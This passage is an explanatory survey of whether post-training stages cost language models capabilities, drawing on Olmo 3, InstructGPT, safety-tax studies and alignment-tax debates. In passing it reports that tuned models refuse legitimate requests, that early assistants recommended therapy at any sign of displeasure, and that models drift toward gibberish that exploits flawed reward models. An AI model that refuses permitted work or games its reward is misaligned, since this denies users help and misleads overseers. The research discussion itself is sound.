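# Whether pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training trade off capabilities in language models

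## The training stages and what would count as a trade-off

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train the network to predict text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

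All the stages adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's output, but towards different goals. A later stage can therefore damage what an earlier one built, and an earlier stage can leave the weights in a state that makes later training less effective. Researchers disagree about how much this happens in practice. Some think post-training makes a model lose abilities. Others think it mostly brings out abilities that were already there, and some theorists attribute certain losses of ability to the training objectives themselves.

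### What each stage optimises

Pre-training has the simplest objective. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, a network with weights $\theta$ gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token to which the network gave a 50% probability adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one given 1% adds about 4.6. The formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) attributes both invented facts and poor instruction-following to this, since the objective rewards whatever is probable in a document. This stage produces a base model.

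Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, uses the same loss as pre-training but different text. People or stronger models write good responses to a large set of instructions, and the network learns to predict those responses token by token. This trains it to imitate, and never scores a whole response that it wrote itself. During training the model always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

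Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does score whole responses. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and then adjust the language model $\pi_\theta$ so that the responses it samples earn a high reward $r$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

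Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the stage, usually the instruction-tuned one. The KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that change. Without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that scores well only because the reward model is flawed. The argument that some losses are unavoidable starts from this objective's exact solution.

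Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on ranked pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two responses counts. The loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

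Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with a check. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code against tests. In the common version, the model samples a group of responses to one problem, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. If all the responses fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them, so the method works on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

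Suppose someone asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. The arithmetic is the same throughout the following responses, which are invented to show a typical pattern. A base model may well continue with another exercise about trains, because a page with one such question usually has more. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) had to set stop sequences for base models for this reason in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. After instruction tuning, the model answers "2 hours 35 minutes", in the style of the example responses it was trained on. After preference training, it might count two hours to 16:10, add 35 minutes, and offer help with the rest of the timetable, if the raters favoured responses like that. RLVR would probably lengthen the working, perhaps with a second check, and put the result where the checking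 program looks for it.

### Olmo 3, a model with its stages on view

Most developers publish only the finished model, or the finished model and its base. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every stage of Olmo 3, together with the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. A few older open families also provide their data and a checkpoint for every stage, and the experiments in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) use several of them. The newer family in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) has only base models, so it has no tuned stages to compare.

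Olmo 3's base training has three parts. The network first reads up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. "Midtraining" adds 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a last stretch of 50 or 100 billion tokens teaches the model to handle long documents. From there the family splits into three lines:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. It goes through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.
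- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and then goes through its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, on different data.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

Think and Instruct share their methods but differ in their data, so outsiders can begin to separate the effects of data from those of method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took this approach with 13 of the 7B checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to find where responses lose variety.

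Olmo 3 does not follow the standard training stages exactly, though. Its reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, and a judge model supplies the reward for open-ended chat, so only part of that stage uses verifiable rewards in the strict sense. Ai2 also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the base model's midtraining. When Ettinger and colleagues left them out of a trial run, the average mathematics score was 43.1 instead of 48.7. So when Olmo 3's base model is compared with its tuned versions, both have had some exposure to instructions, and the tuned versions have had much more.

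The 32B Think model's scores after each stage show what such a release makes visible:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit constraints) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality, by a judge model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

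Mathematics scores rise throughout tuning. Factual recall, measured by PopQA, rises with DPO, then falls about six points during reinforcement learning. The typical spread between repeated PopQA runs is under 0.2 points, so the drop is not noise, and both sizes of Instruct show the same rise and fall. Scores can also fall before tuning. In the 32B base model, the mathematics average fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during the long-document stage.

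### What a trade-off would be

The usual measure is the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the model before tuning, and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the model after it. A positive tax means the score fell. The same subtraction works between any two stages. From DPO to the end of reinforcement learning, the table gives a tax of 6.1 points on PopQA and of −7.4 points, a gain, on AIME.

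A loss of capability is hard to interpret without knowing what the tuning achieved. A developer can always reduce the loss by tuning less, so *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target. Average scores can also hide losses. If a model loses 100 correct answers on a 1,000-question test and gains 100 others, its score stays the same, yet knowing one president's name does not make up for forgetting another's. Harmon and colleagues therefore count losses and gains separately and subtract the number expected from guessing. With four options per question and 70% accuracy both before and after, their formula attributes about 30 of the 100 losses to chance.

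Even a carefully measured loss may reflect a change in the ability itself or only in the model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when nobody steers it. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On a single attempt, the base model got 56% right and the final Think model 93%. With sixteen attempts per problem, each of the 13 checkpoints solved 94 to 97% of the problems at least once. Tuning had made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve some of the time. A score can therefore change a lot while the range of solvable problems barely changes, though harder problems may behave differently because GSM8K is easy by now. A score can also fall without a loss of ability, when a tuned model refuses or hedges by default but would do the task if asked differently.

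When a model does stop producing something, the ability may be erased, so that only retraining can restore it, or suppressed, so that another prompt, more samples or a small change to the weights can bring it back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes erasure mainly to repeated supervised tuning and suppression to preference training, and uses "alignment tax" only for suppression, which is narrower than the usual meaning. It proposes testing for erasure by looking for a sharp rise in the loss on pre-training text, which suppression should not cause. The division between training stages seems too simple. Harmon and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues in which fine-tuning skewed the model's inference about which task it faced but left the capability in place. They also warn that the "forgetting" they report may be a failure to draw out knowledge the model still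 has. Erasure is also harder to prove than suppression, because one successful recovery proves suppression, while a failed attempt may only mean that nobody found the right prompt.

A loss is forced if it follows from the objective, so that any training that reaches the goal causes it, and contingent if it follows from a particular training recipe, such as the choice of data, learning rate or order of stages. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the loss to interference, where safety updates push the weights in directions that other skills depend on. They also list poorly chosen data, misspecified objectives and badly calibrated refusals as causes, and a better recipe could address most of these.

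In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report two losses that depended on how the model was trained. When they trained a 7B SFT model further to imitate responses from Qwen3 32B, another open model, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen responses in DPO pairs, with rejected responses from a much weaker model, the average rose to 72.9. Reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone lowered chat scores, while using a mixture of tasks prevented that drop and improved instruction-following by about the same amount.

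Some losses fall in between because the number of training tokens is limited. In trial midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens, a model trained on a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics, and one trained on a mix heavy in question answering scored 27.5. On non-science multiple choice, the first scored 69.6 and the second 78.1. In a run of fixed length, more tokens on one subject leave fewer for the other, though a longer run might have included enough of both.

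### Why base and tuned models are hard to compare

The subtraction in the definition is valid only if the same test can measure both models. Often it can't, because a base model continues text while a tuned model answers requests, so a prompt that is natural for one is unnatural for the other. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. Each format suits its model, but the two scores then come from slightly different tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses one format for all models in its main experiment and acknowledges that this could put the tuned ones at an unfair disadvantage. A follow-up retested 21 tuned models on the questions in the format they were trained on.

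The choice of prompt can determine whether a tuned model or its base version scores higher. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), tuned models beat their base versions on GSM8K when the prompt contained worked examples. Without the examples they fell behind, by 32.7% for LLaMA3-70B and 31.2% for Kimi-K2. The two groups of models also used different methods to pick an answer from several candidates, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. I would not treat a reversal of that size as a measure of arithmetic ability, and quoting either result without the other would be misleading.

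Worked examples in the prompt help a base model considerably, but don't make it equivalent to a tuned one. In a small trial in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points, most of the way to the tuned version's accuracy. Even then, the base model wrote its reasoning in numbered steps, the format the experiment needed, at most 22% of the time. An experiment that depends on that format would have recorded the ability as missing.

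Tuned models are also meant to be prompted with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These markers alone can sharply lower a score. When Ettinger and colleagues included them in midtraining data, the model began to emit them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the grading program failed to find the answer. With ordinary text in place of the special markers, the score was 46.02. The best available control is to run both base and tuned models with and without the template, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does, to separate the effect of the template from the effect of the weights.

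Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token, and at zero it never does. Karouzos and colleagues ran every checkpoint at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This makes the base model's output less varied than it would be at 1.0, but using each model's recommended setting would have made it hard to separate the effect of training from the effect of temperature.

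Length is harder to control, because training changes it. Judge models tend to rate longer responses higher, so models trained on preference data learn to write longer responses as well as better ones. In the chat data for Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens. Mathematics scores after DPO were lower than without the limit, since longer working helps with hard problems, but Ai2's informal testers nearly always preferred the shorter responses. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the limit performed better, so comparing the two versions only after DPO would have made the limit look harmful.

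Olmo 3 removes only some of these difficulties. It uses the same tests and conditions for all tuned checkpoints, from SFT onwards, so their scores can be compared directly. It evaluates the base models with different prompts on a different set of tests, which does not include PopQA. To measure any capability lost between the base model and the first tuned checkpoint, someone has to test both under a common set-up and justify the choice of prompt.

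## The view that later training costs the model abilities

Some researchers think that post-training overwrites part of what a model learned from text. A reward for helpful or harmless responses has no term for preserving French grammar or reading comprehension, so training can change the weights behind those skills without lowering the reward. The KL penalty restrains such changes only on the prompts that the developer uses for tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) states that safety tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The experiments support the weaker claim that losses are common and sometimes large, but that their size depends heavily on the training recipe.

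### From a general cost to a drop in scores

The term "alignment tax" originally covered more than test scores. The earliest use listed in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano worried about a tension between an AI being competent and "robustly trying to do what I want". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax broadly as any extra cost of making a system aligned, including developer time, computing power and lost performance. According to EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two responses, getting developers to pay the tax and finding methods that reduce it.

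OpenAI's work on InstructGPT attached numbers to the narrower meaning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model. They tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with written responses, then applied RLHF on 31,000 more prompts. Raters preferred the largest finished model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Its scores on several public tests would have fallen, though, if the team had used ordinary RLHF. The table gives results for the version with 175 billion weights, with worked examples in the prompt:

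| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

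After ordinary RLHF, the model's translation score fell by a third and its SQuADv2 score fell by a quarter, but its RTE score rose by ten points.

The last column shows the remedy. While the reinforcement learning ran, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict pre-training text, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

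The first part is the usual RLHF objective, with its KL penalty. The second rewards the model for giving high probability to documents from the pre-training data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding the second part roughly doubled the training time and barely changed the raters' preferences. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In the smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, raising the penalty's weight $\beta$ to 100 times its default did not recover the lost scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it reduced the reward considerably. Staying close to the old outputs on customers' prompts apparently doesn't protect skills that those prompts rarely use.

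The mix did not remove every loss, and the remaining ones are hard to interpret. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the mixed model 15.2, a gap of 12 points. With examples, the gap was two points. Most of the 12-point drop had already appeared after SFT, which suggests the tuned models may have been answering in a style that scores poorly on DROP. The benchmark scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer, so a full sentence can lose points even when it is right.

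Ouyang and colleagues called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". They worried that a large tax would give people a reason to use the more capable, unaligned model.

### The loss grows with the reward

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) make a stronger case for a trade-off in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, because they tracked the loss of abilities during training. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on chat transcripts and then trained it to give helpful and harmless responses. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best response to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selected responses.

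As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell too, so stopping early could have produced a gain on one kind of test and a loss on another. Lin and colleagues then tried to prevent the forgetting by stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, restricting which changes were possible, and training the model to match its earlier outputs. These methods reduced the forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. This is the best evidence in this early work that forgetting and reward were connected, at least for this kind of model and training recipe.

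The losses look modest for a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral-7B that its developers tuned with DPO. When Lin and colleagues blended its weights with those from before DPO, its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its common sense score barely changed, and its win rate in chat also rose. The blend may not have recovered everything lost during DPO, but these gains are far smaller than the losses in GPT-3.

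Lin and colleagues measured the tax relative to the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model, so their results leave out anything lost during instruction tuning. In the GPT-3 table, that stage alone lowered the translation score by almost five points. Lin and colleagues also mention that Askell and colleagues (2021) found no significant tax, but Askell's team steered the model with a prompt, whereas Lin's team changed the weights.

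GPT-3 dates from 2020, and OpenLLaMA-3B was small even in 2023, so both results are weak evidence about current models. In Olmo 3, from late 2025, reinforcement learning lowered the 32B Think model's factual recall but improved its mathematics and instruction-following. This loss is narrower than the decline in language skills that ordinary RLHF caused in GPT-3.

### GPT-4's calibration

Tuning can also damage a model's calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns its answers a probability of 70%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a subset of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to compare the model's calibration before and after post-training. It groups the model's answers by the probability the model gave them and checks how often the answers in each group were right.

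The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often they are correct, rose from 0.007 in the pre-trained model to 0.074 after post-training, or from less than one percentage point to about seven. Pre-training directly rewards accurate probabilities, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when they match the real frequencies. A preference reward depends on which response the model gives, so it doesn't reward accurate probabilities in the same way.

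The comparison covers one model on one kind of question, and it concerns the model's internal probabilities, not the confidence it expresses in words. Still, it shows a loss that a developer could easily miss, because a model can choose the same answers as before but assign them less accurate probabilities. A later section discusses whether this leads to more hallucination.

### What narrow tuning erodes

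Supervised fine-tuning, like preference training, can cause losses. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) studied supervised fine-tuning with 18 datasets and two models, OLMo-1B and Llama3-8B. For OLMo-1B, they also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pre-training. In one set of experiments, they tuned a model on 6,000 examples of a single task and then tested it on others. They used two classification tasks (deciding whether one sentence implies another and whether two sentences are paraphrases) and two generation tasks (writing summaries and writing questions).

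Models tuned on classification lost an average of 61.4% of their score on generation tasks, compared with the same models before tuning. Models tuned on generation changed by 0.3% on classification, which is not distinguishable from zero. Tuning OLMo-1B on one paraphrase dataset also lowered its scores on other paraphrase datasets, although tuning it on one implication dataset raised its scores on the others.

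Sun and Dredze attribute the asymmetry partly to the tasks. Classification is a special case of generation, so a model that learns to write only labels gets no practice at anything longer, while a model that learns to write summaries can still produce a label. Their method of scoring classification, which checked which label had the highest probability, also contributes. The base models were guessing at random on those tasks, so their scores had little room to fall.

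A loss of 61.4% is severe, but it shouldn't be taken as typical of instruction tuning. A model tuned on 6,000 examples with one-word answers may well answer a request for a summary with one word. Developers wouldn't deploy a chat assistant tuned that way, and they use broad mixtures of instructions, like the one behind Olmo 3, partly to prevent this problem. The experiment does show that narrow data can quickly undo general behaviour, even in a model with extensive pre-training.

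### Safety tuning and reasoning models

The largest recent losses come from safety tuning of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the data five times for each model. They used two datasets. Every response in DirectRefusal has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while the reasoning in SafeChain is long and varies from question to question.

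The main model was s1.1-32B, which started as an instruction-tuned Qwen model. The reasoning score is the average over AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The harmfulness score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got an answer a moderation model classified as harmful.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
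|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen 32B | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by about seven points and left the model almost twice as harmful as the Qwen model it came from. The second row shows that reasoning training had, conversely, made the model much less safe. Huang and colleagues conclude that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

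Results for two other 32B models complicate that conclusion. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, from 55.6% to 54.6%, and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. For LIMO-32B, it lowered the GPQA score by eight points, while harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO-32B lost ability without becoming safer, something about the data itself must be causing some of the loss. Huang and colleagues suspect a mismatch in style, because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, which would make them more familiar to the DeepSeek model than to the other two.

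Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that suspicion on the smaller s1.1-7B. Standard tuning cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5% with the safety dataset DirectRefusal, 21.1% with R1-ACT and 40.7% with a third dataset. The team then had s1.1-7B restate the same safety responses in its own words and trained it on those instead. This time, reasoning accuracy was 48.7% with DirectRefusal and 42.3% with R1-ACT. Compared with standard tuning, the average safety score was lower with DirectRefusal (96.3% instead of 99.5%) and the same with R1-ACT.

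The wording of the responses therefore caused a large part of this tax, but not all of it. Training on the rewritten data still lowered scores by at least nine points, and rewriting the third dataset, STAR-1, recovered only 3.4. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. Five passes over a full safety dataset may therefore be far more training than this behaviour requires, and the excess could account for some of the loss.

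Their results include another drop, which safety tuning did not cause. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a plain instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4%, while s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, even though its mathematics had improved greatly. The evaluation limited working and answer together to 5,000 tokens, so long-winded reasoning may explain some of the drop. Whatever its cause, the drop is not visible in the reasoning average of 57.8%.

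A more mechanical account of the tax comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. At each training step, one gradient gives the direction that improves safety, $g_s$, and another gives the direction that improves reasoning, $g_r$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the reasoning performance lost by adding the safety update is approximately

$$-\eta \langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

The term in angle brackets is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict, and a loss appears only when they conflict. The SAVeR² method removes the part of the safety update that conflicts with reasoning, and it trains on reasoning problems at the same time. The team tested models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights and reports better safety with no loss of general reasoning.

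That result, from November 2026, is hard to reconcile with the claim that later training "inevitably" reduces a model's abilities. The mathematics guarantees only that each small step does no harm to first order, and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training mix, so other skills could still suffer. But on this account, the loss comes from conflicts between particular updates, which a developer can look for and reduce.

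### Longer pre-training can make tuning harder

In all of these experiments, a later stage damages abilities the model gained in an earlier one. An earlier stage can also make a model more easily damaged by tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pre-training, choosing the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

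The base model kept improving with more pre-training, but the tuned model did worse after 3 trillion tokens of pre-training than after 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, its results fell to the level of a model pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", although the drops on these two tests were small.

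They explain it by progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model trains, the more it loses from a change of a given size to its weights. To test this, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the benefit of training on more text outweighs the added sensitivity, but beyond some point it no longer does, and further pre-training makes the tuned model worse.

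In a simplified network with two linear layers, they could derive where that point lies. The network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$th pattern, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, then learning that pattern changes the noisy network's error by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

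Learning the pattern removes $\sigma_n^2$ of error, but the noise then adds at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ because it disturbs the new pattern too. Learning strong patterns still reduces the total error, but once the remaining patterns are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning each new one increases it. Larger changes to the weights make this happen earlier. Penalising changes during tuning delays it but also makes the network learn the new task less well.

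It is unclear whether this matters for full-sized models. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have reached the turning point yet. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per weight. Three trillion tokens is about 150 times that amount for a model with 1 billion weights, but only about 21 times for one with 7 billion. Olmo 3 7B, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, is between the two at about 42 times.

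The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single training run, in which the learning rate was still changing, so they differed in more than the amount of text. The experiments with small models removed that problem, but at a scale far below anything in use. Sun and Dredze, who also worked with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, found that further pre-training can improve a model in ways that show up only after fine-tuning. This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding if extra text helps with the task that the tuning teaches and hurts elsewhere. Springer and colleagues saw this pattern in their image-and-text tuning experiments, where the score on the new task kept rising while some other abilities declined. Their instruction-tuning result is harder to reconcile with Sun and Dredze's finding, because the target task suffered too.

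### Small models, old recipes and few tests

Much of the evidence for this view comes from models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and researchers still use models of this size. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO, RLHF and two related methods using LLaMA-7B, which was three years old by then. The InstructGPT results don't support the idea that larger models have more room to keep old skills while learning new ones. Ordinary RLHF lowered the SQuADv2 score by about 11 points in the model with 1.3 billion weights, 10 points in the one with 6 billion, and 18 points in the one with 175 billion. With pre-training data mixed in, all three stayed within two points of GPT-3, so in this case the training method affected the score far more than model size did.

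The training recipes are the bigger weakness in this evidence. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified pipeline, with safety tuning as a separate last step that uses only safety data. The pipeline was inspired by the work on DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve harmlessness and reasoning together. Training on one narrow dataset at the end, with nothing to preserve other skills, is close to a worst case. The result is a fair warning to anyone who fine-tunes an open model at home, but it is weak evidence of how much ability a model would lose if a careful developer trained it.

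The averages also rest on few tests, some of them very small. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so when SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score on it from 40% to 30%, the model got three fewer questions right. Those three questions account for nearly half of the seven-point drop in the average. The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal is much too large to dismiss in this way, since accuracy on the 500 questions of MATH500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. But for the smaller losses, a few answers can determine whether there seems to be a trade-off at all. An average can also hide losses on some tests behind gains on others.

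## The view that later training brings abilities out at little cost

Early experiments with preference training also produced gains. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models at the AI company Anthropic. They asked whether such training compromises a large model's abilities, and their answer was "an almost-categorical no". If post-training mostly makes a model use abilities it already has, losses should be small and come mainly from small models, narrow data or unsuitable tests.

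### Preference training helped the larger models

Bai and colleagues used RLHF to train seven models, with 13 million to 52 billion weights, to give helpful and harmless responses. They mixed in no pre-training text and used a KL penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. They then compared each model before and after RLHF on seven tests: MMLU, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag, OpenBookQA (elementary science), the easy and hard parts of ARC, and TriviaQA.

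After RLHF, the average score without worked examples in the prompt rose for the models with 13 and 52 billion weights and fell for the small ones. With examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before. TriviaQA was the only one of the seven tests on which RLHF did not help these two models, and the only one that requires recalling facts without answer options.

The team also applied RLHF, using preference data with almost no code, to models that had trained further on Python. On HumanEval, where a model writes short functions and a program tests them, the largest model improved at every number of attempts allowed, from 1 to 100. But the code model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. RLHF therefore seems to have mainly changed what the model did by default, which fits the idea that the ability was already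 there but makes the gain less impressive.

Model size may not explain why some models gained and others lost. Nearly all the preference data came from conversations with models of 52 billion weights, so the small models learned from judgements about responses unlike their own. Bai and colleagues raise this mismatch as a possible explanation. GPT-3's scores also fell, although it was more than three times as large as their largest model. The seven tests leave out translation and reading comprehension, where GPT-3's scores fell most.

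### How an alignment tax can be negative

The alignment tax is negative when a model scores higher after tuning. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety techniques can make a model more capable, and that developers will then adopt them without pressure. Its main example is RLHF, which makes responses less toxic and which the leading companies all use because it also improves their products.

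Companies do still pay for RLHF in other ways. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, draws on his work on InstructGPT to separate three costs:

- A **performance tax** is the alignment tax in the narrow sense, a loss of ability.
- A **development tax** is the expense of researchers, computing and human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop.
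- A **time-to-deployment tax** is the delay before release. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three.

Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra computation a tuned model needs to match the original. If the tuned model must always write two responses and keep the better one to do this, the tax is 100%. He thinks the tax on language models is well below zero for most uses, because base models are so hard to work with. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to the full GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. He adds that this comparison leaves out refusals of legitimate requests, which could add to the tax.

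Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative also depends on the baseline. In the comments on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, one reader objected that RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. The resulting model may beat a base model, but a model tuned only to be helpful might be more capable than either. I find this objection persuasive, and the Anthropic experiments give it some support. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness judgements, it did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness judgements, and the reverse was also true. Some of their earlier assistants responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. RLHF can therefore improve a model overall even if training it to be harmless takes away some of the gain.

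### Tuning as selection

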